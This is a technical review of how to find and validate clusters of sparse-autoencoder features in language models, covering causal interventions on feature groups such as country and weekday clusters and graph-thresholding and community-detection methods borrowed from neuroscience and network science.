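Song and colleagues found that, under favorable conditions, agreement between seeds rose and fell with how accurately SAEs recovered the true features. They simulated 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But the SAEs had the correct number of features, the TopK versions also had the correct sparsity, and the simulation contained no groups of features.

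*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* ran a control on real text using a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of cutoffs, so the text and architecture alone are not enough to make features stable. A similar test for groups would plant clusters in simulated activations, train several SAEs, and check whether the groups that recur most often are the planted ones.

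## Whether acting on a cluster changes the model's output

A group of features can outperform every baseline and reappear in every retrained dictionary without affecting the model's answers. Researchers test for an effect by switching features off or amplifying them while the model runs. Balcells and colleagues used ablations to test single edges, and the learned link between graph position and amplification concerned single units, but Deng and colleagues intervened on whole groups.

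### Building groups from a few prompts

Deng and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that each contained three examples and an unfinished fourth. One prompt gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ended with "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they took the five most active SAE features at every token. They linked features in adjacent layers if their activations over the prompt had a Pearson correlation above 0.9. After removing generic features, they treated each connected component as a candidate group.

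Such a prompt has just over 30 tokens, and two features that fire only on "China" are perfectly correlated. If one of them also fires on a second token, the correlation stays above 0.9 as long as that activation is less than about half as strong as the one on "China". A cutoff of 0.7 would allow the two activations to be almost equally strong. The China component may therefore be little more than the rare features that respond to the word "China" in successive layers. An analyst could list those features without a graph, and the list might work just as well.

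The team then switched off each component and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. For countries, they selected components whose removal changed the answer meaningfully, and kept only the features that recurred across prompts about the same country. For translation and verbs, they merged several components. The cutoff alone therefore didn't determine the final boundaries.

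### Switching groups off and amplifying them

Removing the China group lowered the probability of Beijing from 97% to under 5% and made Madrid the top answer. The next four answers were also European capitals. Removing the "capital city" group instead lowered the probability of Beijing to 6%, and the model's top answers included "the" and "China". The China group seems to represent the country, and the "capital city" group the type of fact.

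The main experiment used new prompts without examples. The team switched off a group that matched the question and amplified a different one, and they counted a success when the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified group. For example, they asked for China's currency, switched off the China and currency groups, and amplified those for Nigeria and capital cities. The model's top answer was Abuja, with a probability of 70%.

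| Task | Country, word or verb swapped | Type of question swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are strong, and Gemma 2 9B gave similar ones (93%, 97% and 92%). In the verb task, most of the failed outputs after swapping the question type were unintelligible or irrelevant, so the intervention often disrupted the model instead of redirecting it.

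The success rates also depended on how strongly the team amplified the features. They tried 20 strengths, expressed as a share of each feature's maximum activation, and reported the best. Swapping countries worked 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10, but 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25.

A further test measured how switching off groups affected other tasks. With country-fact groups switched off, the model still answered all unrelated country questions and 93% of translation questions correctly. Switching off verb groups lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. The verb groups therefore probably contain features that the model uses for other tasks, which suggests that their boundaries are too wide.

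### Whole groups compared with single features

For country facts, the team repeated the swaps with only the most influential feature of each group. These swaps succeeded 83% of the time for countries, 83% for question types and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole groups. The additional features help, but one feature per group accounts for most of the success.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. If several features together cover a curved region of activation space, changing only one can push the activation out of that region. The difference could also come from the size of the intervention, because at the same strength setting, changing a whole group usually alters the activations more than changing one feature. Deng and colleagues don't report whether they adjusted the strength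 for single features.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the additional features selected using the graph were the right ones. A stronger baseline would ignore the edges, rank all active features by their individual effects, and take as many from the top of the ranking as the group contains.

### The cutoff and the missing random groups

Deng and colleagues report SAE results only at a cutoff of 0.9, and they report no test on random groups of equal size. The other components from each prompt are a partial control, since most had little effect, but they differ from the selected ones in size and activation strength.

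The team did try several cutoffs for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input. They chose 0.7 after inspecting the results. The groups became very large and overlapped, so the team kept only the features unique to each language. Swapping languages then succeeded about 27% of the time. The lower cutoff may not be the only reason the groups were large, because the team also skipped the filter for generic features.

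A side experiment on animals suggests that the boundary can also depend on the question. The group for a species was generally smallest when the prompt asked for its class, larger for its order and largest for its family, and each group contained the smaller ones. Gemma 2 2B often answered these questions incorrectly, so the pattern is only suggestive. By contrast, the main China component was the same for the capital and currency prompts.

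### The weekday circle

In an earlier and better-known example, Engels and colleagues clustered SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, then plotted the part of the activations that each cluster reconstructed. They inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral 7B by hand. In both models, they found clusters in which the weekdays and the months lay in order around a circle.

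Their main intervention didn't use these clusters. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and found the five axes along which the activations on the day's name varied most. Using the known weekdays as labels, they fitted a circle within those axes. They then moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation.

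A second test did use the weekday cluster from layer 8 of Mistral. The team fitted the weekday positions within the plane of the cluster's circle. They measured success as the original answer's score minus the target answer's score, so a lower number is better.

| Source of the circle | Tested at layer 8 | Tested at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday cluster, layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| Task activations, layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.03 |

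The cluster's plane worked slightly less well in its own layer but much better two layers earlier. This is good evidence that clustering found a direction-based structure that the model uses and that isn't specific to one layer.

The intervention is weaker evidence about which features belong in the cluster, because it used a plane that might hardly change if a few features were added or removed. In Mistral, the cluster also covers a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and the test doesn't show whether that region belongs. Engels and colleagues didn't compare the result with planes from other clusters.

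Finding a cluster does not show that the model uses it. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a clear circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about what random guessing among the seven days would give.

### Later findings about the circle

Changing the day on the circle changes the answer, but this doesn't mean the model calculates by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. The model can still use the circle to identify the month or day named in the question, so this finding is compatible with the earlier intervention.

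Engels and colleagues also suggested that positions between two weekdays might represent the time of day, because "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same movement in Llama 3.1 8B, but of at most 6.3°, while adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather caused similar shifts.

Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the model's representation of the day halfway to that of a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance along the direction between early and late times changed the prediction by one to two hours, while moving it that far in a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states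 arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring.

A low cutoff can group all the weekday features, while a higher one can separate the days. The interventions support both groupings, because the days share a plane but each also acts as a separate state.

The circular arrangement probably comes from the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months to how often two months appear together, which depends on how far apart they are in the year. A cluster can therefore reflect a regularity in the text and still affect the model's answers.

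### Why a successful intervention doesn't confirm the boundary

Suppose a group has ten features, but only six affect the answer. Switching off those six, all ten, or all ten plus five irrelevant features would have the same effect. If switching off the ten changes the answer, the group contains features that matter, but the test can't distinguish between the three boundaries.

If a cluster's boundary is correct, removing members should weaken the cluster's effect on the output, and adding outside features should not strengthen it. Testing features one at a time can be misleading. If two features can replace each other, removing both may change the output even though removing either one alone does not. An analyst should therefore also test features in batches.

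Switching off everything outside the group can also show whether the group is missing something. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in one layer of Llama whose output had an alignment above 0.4 with the directions that carry the sum. Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When the team instead switched off all the other neurons in the same feed-forward part, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the 0.4 cutoff had probably excluded some neurons that help with large sums.

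### Random groups of the same size and strength

A random control measures how much damage an intervention of the same size does when it acts on features chosen at random from the dictionary. Each random group should contain as many features as the cluster, and its features should fire about as often and as strongly as the cluster's.

For clusters based on cosine, matching the number and strength of features isn't enough. If n active features each contribute a vector of length 1 and have a cosine of ρ with one another, the length of their sum is

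√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Ten unit-length features with pairwise cosines of 0.5 change the activation by 7.4, while ten at right angles change it by only 3.2. It would take 55 features at right angles to match the larger change. A cluster could therefore have a larger effect just because its members point in similar directions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses this by adding random features until their combined contribution is about as long as the target group's.

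The baseline should also include the SAE's errors. Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions during an intervention, so part of the change in output may come from imperfect reconstruction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by comparing each result with a run that uses the same reconstruction but leaves every feature on.

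Random features can be an easy baseline to beat. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), random features matched for strength had almost no effect on the outputs tested. But *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that removing a circuit, a set of model parts that researchers believe performs a task, didn't always do more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size.

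### Groups from neighbouring cutoffs

Random groups show whether the cluster matters more than an arbitrary selection, but the boundary needs a comparison with slightly different versions of the same cluster. An analyst could rebuild the China group at several cutoffs and repeat the intervention on each version. The results might look like this invented example:

| Cutoff | Features in the group | China questions still correct | Japan questions still correct |
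|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 35 | 5% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 0% | 45% |

The group at 0.95 is too small, because the model still answers many questions about China. At 0.70 the group also contains features needed to answer questions about Japan. The results at 0.90 and 0.80 are nearly the same, so the analyst should examine the 15 features that join the group between those cutoffs, alone and together with the original 20. The comparison should use the model's answers, because switching off a feature can also change which features a later SAE selects.

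If the 15 features have no more effect than matched random features in either test, these questions provide no evidence for including them. They may still matter for other questions. For example, a feature for Chinese history might not affect the model's answers about the capital or the currency but be essential for a question about the Ming dynasty.

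## Ways to choose edges without one arbitrary cutoff

Rebuilding a group at several cutoffs and intervening on each version takes a lot of work. Researchers in other fields have looked for rules that derive the edges from the data instead. Brain imaging researchers, who build graphs connecting regions whose activity correlates during a scan, faced the problem early.

### Experience from brain imaging

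Masuda and colleagues' review describes a comparison of children with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder at correlation cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.5. The groups differed significantly in local efficiency, which reflects how well a region's neighbours are connected to one another, at some cutoffs but not at others. A study with a single cutoff could therefore have reported either result.

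A fixed cutoff can make patients' brain networks look less organized only because they have fewer edges. Giving everyone the same number of edges avoids this but creates a different bias. Bordier, Nicolini and Bifone (2017), in *Graph analysis and modularity of brain functional connectivity networks*, note that schizophrenia and autism have been linked to weaker connectivity. With the number of edges fixed, a patient's graph would include more weak, possibly spurious edges, and could look more random for that reason alone. Fixing the number of edges also hides any real difference in the number of strong correlations.

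*Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (Simpson, Bowman and Laurienti, 2013) found no consensus on the best approach. An analyst who compares feature graphs from two layers faces the same trade-off if typical similarities differ between the layers. Averaging a result over many cutoffs only partly helps, because the analyst still has to choose the range of cutoffs.

### Cutoffs set by percolation

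Bordier and colleagues raise the cutoff until the largest component starts to break apart, then use that value for community detection. They expected this value to balance removing noise against losing real but weak edges.

To test this, they generated graphs of 600 nodes with planted groups of 5 to 50 nodes. On average, a fifth of a node's edges led outside its group. The three community detection algorithms were Louvain, InfoMap and Asymptotical Surprise, which compares the density inside groups with that of a random graph. They first ran community detection on the graphs directly. They then used each graph to simulate brain scans of 20, 40 or 60 subjects, with 150 time points and at two noise levels, and averaged the correlations over subjects.

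In the noisy data, raising the cutoff first improved the match with the planted groups and then worsened it. The percolation cutoff was close to the best value for all three algorithms. In the noiseless graphs, removing edges did not help, and the match began to worsen at the percolation cutoff.

The evidence comes entirely from simulations. They used only one level of mixing between groups and few repetitions (nine without noise, and five per setting with noise). Every simulated node belonged to a group, whereas a feature dictionary may contain thousands of features that aren't closely related to any others.

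The rule would work well for the two planted groups of 100 features discussed earlier. Their largest component breaks apart near a cosine of 0.42, where each feature still has about 42 edges within its group and about one edge connects the two groups. Community detection can easily separate the groups there. The rule suits only community detection, because connected components would put all 200 features in one cluster just below this cutoff.

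Zamani Esfahlani and Sayama (2017) use the highest cutoff that keeps the original graph's largest component whole (*A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis*). They judge the result by how closely the unweighted graph matches properties of the weighted one, such as its modularity. Matching the weighted graph is a different goal from finding true groups, because if the weighted graph is noisy, an accurate copy will be noisy too.

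In the strict version of Zamani Esfahlani and Sayama's rule, one unusual feature can set the cutoff for the whole dictionary. For 16,384 evenly spread random directions in 2,304 dimensions, connecting them all requires a cutoff of about 0.068, which gives a mean degree near 10. The giant component disappears only at 0.080, where the mean degree is 1. Two rules based on percolation can therefore differ tenfold in the number of edges they keep. A looser version keeps only a share of the component, but the analyst has to choose that share.

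### Nearest neighbours and spanning trees

A nearest-neighbour graph connects each feature to the k features most similar to it, so it adapts to differences in density.

In the six-feature example, k = 1 and k = 2 both give the days and the religious features as separate components. With k = 3, there are only two other days for Monday to connect to, so its third edge goes to church, at a similarity of 0.10. Five edges now connect the two groups. A family with k or fewer members must have edges to features outside it, however distinct it is. A generic feature can also become a hub by appearing in many other features' lists. Keeping an edge only when each feature is on the other's list limits this, but can leave some features isolated.

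These graphs also have a percolation transition. In *Explosive percolation in thresholded networks*, Hayasaka (2015) built them from stock prices, air traffic, yeast genes and brain scans, adding the edge from each node to its nearest neighbour first, then the edges to second neighbours, and so on. In all four kinds of data, the largest component began to grow rapidly around the point where the second neighbours started. According to earlier work that Hayasaka cites, about three neighbours per node usually connect the whole graph. Since k, the number of neighbours, must be a whole number, an analyst has few values to choose from between a fragmented graph and one large component. Engels and colleagues avoided this by also requiring a cosine of at least 0.5, which brought back a cutoff.

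The maximum spanning tree has no settings to choose. The analyst adds edges from most to least similar, skipping any edge that would close a loop. The tree connects N features with N − 1 edges. It contains the same information as single-linkage clustering, so in the six-feature example its five edges are the ones whose similarities determined the mergers. The similarity of the tree's weakest edge is also the cutoff that Zamani Esfahlani and Sayama's strict rule would find in a fully connected graph, so their slow search is unnecessary for such a graph.

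Because the tree has no triangles, it cannot show whether a group is densely connected. Community detection on it is also misleading, because any large tree without big hubs can be cut into pieces with few edges between them, which gives high modularity whatever the data. Masuda and colleagues describe a variant that keeps more edges, the planar maximally filtered graph. It adds the strongest edges that still allow the graph to be drawn on a flat surface without crossings, giving 3N − 6 edges for N nodes. But seven weekday features could then share at most 15 of their 21 possible edges, and there is no obvious reason why relations between features should form a planar graph.

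### The disparity filter

Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, proposed a filter that judges each edge against the other edges of the same node. Suppose that a node has k edges, and one of them carries a share p of their total weight. The null model divides the total at random, like a stick broken at k − 1 random points. The probability that a given piece is at least as large as p is then

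(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

If a node has 10 edges and one of them carries 40% of the node's total weight, that edge has a p-value of 0.6⁹, or about 0.01. *Uncovering the hidden geometry behind metabolic networks* (2011) explains that the filter keeps an edge if it is significant for at least one of its two nodes. A weakly connected node can therefore keep its most important edges. *backbone* (2022), which presents software for such filters, shows a small network in which the filter preserves several hubs and their spokes, while a cutoff at the mean weight does not.

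The filter can delete every edge within a family of closely related features. If 20 features are all equally similar to one another and have no other edges, each edge carries 1/19 of a feature's weight and has a p-value of 0.38, so none would survive at a level of 0.05. If the analyst had kept the thousands of weak edges to other features, each feature's 19 edges within the family would have stood out. Applying a similarity cutoff before the filter, which is tempting for a large dictionary, can therefore reverse the result.

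Keeping the weak edges also lets through enough chance edges to connect most of the dictionary. When k is large, an edge passes at the 0.01 level if it is at least about 4.6 times as heavy as the node's average edge. For the 16,384 random directions, with negative cosines removed, this amounts to a cosine cutoff of about 0.077. The mean degree is then about 2, and about 80% of the directions are in one component, because the filter tests millions of pairs and many pass by chance even at the 0.01 level.

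### Edges that a null model cannot explain

Scola, the method of Kojaku and Masuda, compares the whole correlation matrix with a null model. It writes the matrix as

C = C_null + W

and places an edge wherever the estimated W is not zero. A penalty pushes most entries of W to zero, with a smaller penalty on pairs that deviate strongly from the null. The extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC), a score that rewards fit and penalizes the number of edges, sets the strength of the penalty. It can also choose between null models.

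Kojaku and Masuda tested Scola on correlations between the products that countries export. They also built a graph with the same number of edges by connecting the pairs above a correlation cutoff. Of those pairs, 56% had no edge in the Scola graph for 1972–1991, and 93% had none for 1992–2011. A strong correlation is therefore often unsurprising once the null model accounts for how strongly each product correlates with all the others.

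Scola's matrix also predicted exports ten years later with a squared error 1.5 to 3 times lower than the raw correlations did. This is good evidence against using all the raw correlations, but it doesn't directly show that Scola's edges are better than thresholded ones, because a thresholded graph makes no such predictions.

Scola is hard to use on a feature dictionary because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. It took about three hours on 1,930 nodes, so at that rate 16,384 features would take about 11 weeks.

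The second obstacle is that more text makes ever weaker correlations statistically significant. With a million independent tokens and Kojaku and Masuda's settings, adding an edge improves the EBIC if it raises the log-likelihood by about 17. A single pair reaches this when its correlation differs from the null by only about 0.006, which almost any shared topic or grammatical pattern could cause. The edges would be statistically sound, but the graph might be too dense to contain useful components. Any rule that keeps all statistically significant correlations has the same problem. The analyst then needs to set a minimum effect size, which is another cutoff.

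### Partial correlations and the graphical lasso

Scola still counts an indirect relation as an edge if the null model doesn't predict it. Partial correlation removes such relations, like the conditional-dependence graph described earlier. If Ω is the inverse of the covariance matrix, the partial correlation of features i and j is

−Ωᵢⱼ / √(Ωᵢᵢ Ωⱼⱼ)

The inverse exists only if there are at least as many samples as features, and it is noisy if there are only slightly more. According to Masuda and colleagues' formulas for normally distributed data, near-zero partial correlations vary by about 1/√(L − N − 1) for N features and L samples, compared with 1/√(L − 3) for ordinary correlations. With 16,384 features and 20,000 independent tokens, partial correlations are more than twice as noisy as ordinary ones, but the difference almost disappears with a million tokens.

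The graphical lasso copes with fewer samples by estimating an inverse with many zeros. It minimizes

−ln det Ω + tr(SΩ) + λ Σ |Ωᵢⱼ|

where S is the sample covariance matrix. The first two terms measure how badly Ω fits the data, and the last is an L1 penalty like the one in the earlier regressions, which approximate the same kind of graph at a lower cost.

Unfortunately, partial correlation weakens the edges inside large groups. If n features all have correlation ρ with one another, each partial correlation within the group is

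ρ / (1 + (n − 2)ρ)

For ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.33 in a group of three, 0.14 in a group of seven and 0.05 in a group of 20. The value falls because each feature adds less information about another when the group contains more correlated features. A cutoff or penalty that keeps the small group could therefore delete the large one, although the ordinary correlations are equally strong in both.

The method is better for tracing direct relations than for finding families of similar features. Some neuroscience studies that Masuda and colleagues cite found that partial correlations matched the brain's anatomical wiring more closely than ordinary correlations did. A feature dictionary has no comparable wiring diagram, although ablations can test individual links. In Kojaku and Masuda's economic data, the graphical lasso's EBIC scores were among the worst of the methods they compared. They got better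 scores when they replaced its assumption of independent signals with other null models.

### Removing noise from the whole matrix

MacMahon and Garlaschelli avoid choosing edges altogether. In *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013), they split the correlation matrix into components, each consisting of an eigenvector (a pattern across all features) and an eigenvalue that gives its strength. For N independent signals with L samples each, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues stay below about

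λ₊ = (1 + √(N/L))²

Components below this bound count as noise. For 16,384 features and a million tokens, the bound is about 1.27.

In stock prices, the largest component usually represents the movement of the whole market, and every entry of its eigenvector is positive. If it is kept, all the remaining correlations may be positive, in which case the best division is a single group. MacMahon and Garlaschelli therefore remove it along with the noise, then search for the division with the highest total of remaining correlations within groups. They use a version of modularity that replaces the usual degree-based expectation with the removed components.

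This approach has found groups that a cutoff missed. Masuda and colleagues describe its use on neurons in the biological clock of mice. Neither a global cutoff nor ordinary modularity separated the neurons into groups with positive correlations within each group and negative correlations between groups. After removing the noise and the common rhythm, the researchers found an inner and an outer group whose relationship changed with the length of the day.

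But removing the largest component is a judgement call. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) applied the method to dengue fever data, could not identify a counterpart to the market movement, and removed only the noise. In a feature dictionary, the largest component might separate code from prose. Its eigenvector would then have both positive and negative entries, and removing the component would delete a real division.

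The choice of null model can also determine whether any significant groups are found. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) found no significant communities in any of five real datasets when the null model included noise and a global trend. With the simpler HQS null, it found significant communities even in matrices calculated from the configuration model, which contain no planted groups.

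#### Why rare features are a problem

The derivation of λ₊ assumes independent samples from a normal distribution, but SAE features are zero on most tokens. Suppose ten otherwise unrelated features each fire on 10 of a million tokens, always at the same strength, and all ten fire on one unusual token, such as a piece of corrupted text. Any two of them then have a correlation of about 0.1. Together they produce an eigenvalue of about 1.9, well above the cutoff of 1.27, so the method would count them as a real group because of a single shared token.

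Long runs of activity also make the bound too low. If features stay active across neighboring tokens as they would under a 30-token moving average, a million tokens contain roughly as much information as 50,000 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2.5. Removing very rare features and estimating the largest noise eigenvalue from block-shuffled activations would be safer than using the formula, but both steps add settings to choose.

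### Cutoffs chosen by held-out data

Another option is to choose the cutoff by how well the resulting communities fit new data. In *Cross-validation of correlation networks using modular structure*, Neuman, Jonsson and colleagues (2022) split the samples into training and test halves. For each cutoff τ, they build a graph from each half and use InfoMap to find communities in the training graph. InfoMap looks for the division into communities that gives the shortest description of a random walk on the graph. A good division shortens the description because the walker stays inside a community for many steps.

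They then apply the training communities to the test graph and calculate the relative saving

l(τ) = [L_test(1) − L_test(M)] / L_test(1)

where L_test(M) is the description length with the training communities and L_test(1) is the length with all nodes in one group. The best cutoff has the largest saving, provided that the saving is positive and there is more than one community. On the training graph, by contrast, a higher cutoff kept increasing the saving in their gene data, because sparse graphs are easy to divide.

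Neuman and colleagues tested the method on eight planted groups of 30 nodes, with correlations of 0.3 within groups. No cutoff qualified with 50 or 70 samples, but one did with 90. The method's ability to reject every cutoff is useful because most other methods return a graph even when the data are too poor to support one. With enough samples, the communities matched the planted groups with an adjusted mutual information above 0.8.

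They also compared cross-validation with weighted gene co-expression network analysis (WGCNA), a standard method for gene networks. WGCNA keeps all pairs and gives each a weight of |ρ|^β. With β = 8, a correlation of 0.9 has a weight of 0.43 and one of 0.5 has a weight of 0.004, so the weighting acts like a gradual cutoff. Analysts choose β so that the node degrees roughly follow a power law. On genes of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, cross-validation selected a cutoff of about 0.75 and gave more communities than WGCNA. They concluded that WGCNA underfits, meaning it misses real groups.

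That conclusion is only partly convincing. The true gene groups are unknown, and the test favors graphs that InfoMap can divide, because it uses InfoMap both to choose the cutoff and to make the comparison. But WGCNA's own criterion, a degree distribution that looks like a power law, is also weak evidence for a value of β, since Cantwell and colleagues produced such distributions in simulations without any groups.

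For features, the analyst should split the text by document, because if tokens from one document end up in both halves, their shared topic can make the communities appear to generalize. Even a careful split only shows that the groups recur in similar text.

### The choices that remain

Each of these methods replaces the similarity cutoff with another choice. The new choice is an improvement when the analyst has a reason for it that doesn't depend on how the clusters look.

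| Method | Remaining choice | Easier to justify when |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation cutoff | how much of the largest component must stay whole | nearly every feature belongs to some group |
| Nearest neighbours | k | the smallest family of interest has more than k members |
| Maximum spanning tree | where to cut the tree | the aim is an overview, without firm groups |
| Disparity filter | significance level, edges to include at the start | features differ greatly in their typical similarity |
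| Scola | null model | there is a specific ordinary explanation to rule out |
| Graphical lasso | penalty λ | the question is about direct relations |
| Random matrix theory | whether to remove the largest component | features fire often and the text is plentiful |
| Cross-validation | community algorithm, way of splitting the text | the groups should predict co-firing in new documents |

The similarity measure also limits which methods can be used. Decoder cosines don't come from samples of text, so there are no documents to hold out. Their matrix also has no inverse when a dictionary has more features than dimensions, which rules out ordinary partial correlations. Nearest neighbours, spanning trees and the disparity filter need only a table of similarities, so they work with any measure, though the disparity filter requires nonnegative weights.

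Masuda and colleagues also recommend checking whether results are robust to these settings. For a nearest-neighbour graph of decoder directions, that could mean repeating the clustering with k from 2 to 10 and comparing each result with the clustering of random directions that have the same spread. If the seven weekday features stay together up to k = 6 and merge with other features at higher k, the merger isn't evidence against a weekday cluster, because each weekday has only six others to link to and any further neighbours must come from outside the group.

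## Ways to find clusters at many scales

A weekday group that stays together for every k from 2 to 6 is more convincing than one that appears only at k = 4. Several methods build on this idea by varying a setting that controls group size and reporting which groups persist, instead of returning a single division. This approach suits a field in which researchers don't agree on what a community is, as Fortunato and Hric (2016) point out in *Community detection in networks*.

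### Plateaus and agreement between divisions

A plateau is a range of the scale setting over which the best division stays the same, or nearly so. To find plateaus, the analyst needs a measure of how much two divisions differ. One option is the variation of information:

VI(C, D) = H(C|D) + H(D|C)

H(C|D) is the average number of bits needed to state a feature's group in division C when its group in D is known. VI is 0 for identical divisions. In the six-feature example, the division into days and religion is 1 bit away from the division that puts all six features in one group. It is 0.46 bits away from the division that differs only in giving Sunday its own group.

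Adjusted mutual information corrects for chance agreement:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H(C) + H(D)) − E[I])

I is the information that the two divisions share, H is the information in each one, and E[I] is the average of I over random divisions with the same group sizes. The correction matters when there are many small groups, because such divisions share a lot of information by chance.

Both measures are insensitive to small families in a large dictionary. If a group of 14 features in a dictionary of 16,384 splits into two families of seven, VI changes by only 0.0009 bits. An analyst interested in weekday features should therefore also track them separately.

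### The constant Potts model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed a score that does not depend on the size of the graph:

Σ_c [e_c − γ · n_c²/2]

where e_c is the number of edges inside group c and n_c is its number of nodes. Merging groups A and B, with e edges between them, adds e to the first term and γ·n_A·n_B to the penalty. Merging therefore pays only if e/(n_A·n_B), the density of edges between the groups, is above γ.

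Two five-node cliques have 25 possible edges between them. If one of these exists, they merge only when γ is below 1/25, whether the graph has 30 cliques or 30,000. Modularity, by contrast, merges the same cliques once the ring is large enough. The formula of Traag and colleagues gives these plateaus for the ring of 30 cliques:

| γ | Best division |
|---|---|
| 0.04 to 1 | 30 single cliques |
| 0.013 to 0.04 | 15 pairs |
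| 0.007 to 0.013 | 10 groups of three |

The single cliques persist over a 25-fold range of γ and the pairs over a threefold range. The pairs have a plateau even though there are two equally good ways to pair the cliques, so repeated runs would disagree about which neighbour each clique joins.

The score also works on weighted graphs, so the analyst can keep every similarity without choosing a cutoff. Two groups then merge when the average similarity between them exceeds γ. For the six features, the days and the religious features form two groups for every γ from 0.15 to 0.60. With connected components, the same two groups exist only for cutoffs from 0.45 to 0.62. Both methods use the same data, so the length of a plateau depends partly on the method.

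Traag and colleagues call a method resolution-limit-free if the groups it finds remain the best division when an analyst reruns the method on any subset of them. An analyst can therefore check the features around the weekdays without rerunning the method on the rest of the dictionary.

The property does not help with choosing γ. In tests on graphs with planted groups, the team first set γ halfway between the densities inside and outside the true groups. The model and modularity with a corrected γ both did very well, and modularity did better when most edges led outside the groups. When the team instead set γ to the average density of the whole graph, the results were much worse, so choosing the right scale mattered more than avoiding the resolution limit. Fernando and Guitchounts used a fixed-density score of this kind in their residual-stream study, so their communities depend on the value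 they fixed.

A single γ may also not suit every group. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues concluded in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (2008) that, for an earlier Potts model, one global criterion does not seem enough to find all communities if their sizes vary widely. The constant Potts model has a similar problem with density. Two cliques the size of the weekday group (seven features each), joined by one edge, stay separate only if γ is above 0.0204 (1/49). The broad group of 500 features with ten random edges each has a density of 0.0200, so a γ that high splits it up. Following each group over its own range of γ avoids having to choose between keeping the cliques separate and keeping the broad group whole.

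### Markov stability

Markov stability uses a random walker that moves along edges. As *Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks* (2015) defines it, the score of a division at time t is

R(t) = Σ_c [P_c(t) − (K_c/2m)²]

where P_c(t) is the probability that the walker is in group c both at the start and at time t, K_c is the group's total degree and m is the number of edges. The second term is the probability that two independent walkers are both in c. A good group therefore holds the walker for longer than chance would predict.

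In the long run, the walker crosses every edge equally often. The probability that it is still in its group after one step is therefore the share of edges inside groups, and R(1) is ordinary modularity. Longer times favor larger groups.

In the ring of 30 cliques, the walker leaves its clique with probability 1/11 per step and leaves a pair of cliques with probability 1/22. Pairs start to score higher than single cliques at about 0.7 steps, or about 0.07 steps with 300 cliques. The right time still depends on the size of the graph, so a sweep has to start early enough to find the smallest groups.

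*The stability of a graph partition* (2013) stresses that the method produces a sequence of divisions, each optimal over some interval of time, rather than one best division. *Graph-based data clustering via multiscale community detection* (2019) applies the method to graphs built from similarity data, the kind an analyst would build from a feature dictionary. It looks for divisions that stay optimal over a long interval and measures how much the divisions at different times differ.

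### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN starts from the single-linkage tree but makes chaining less likely and discards very small branches. It has five steps:

1. For each feature, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This core distance is large in sparse regions.
2. Replace the distance between two features with the largest of three numbers: their distance and their two core distances. This moves isolated features away from everything else, so a lone bridge is less likely to join two groups.
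3. Build the single-linkage tree from the new distances.
4. Follow the tree from the top down. Count a split as real only if both sides have at least the minimum cluster size. Otherwise, treat the smaller side as features that drop out of the cluster.
5. Score each cluster by adding up, over its features, 1/(distance at which the feature drops out) − 1/(distance at which the cluster appears). Keep the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total, and label all other features as noise.

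For the six features, let the distance be 1 minus the cosine, k = 2 and the minimum cluster size 3. The day features join at a distance of 0.42, the religious features at 0.45, and the two groups at 0.55. Both sides of the top split have three features, so HDBSCAN returns both groups. With a minimum cluster size of 4, neither side is large enough, and HDBSCAN with its usual settings labels all six features as noise.

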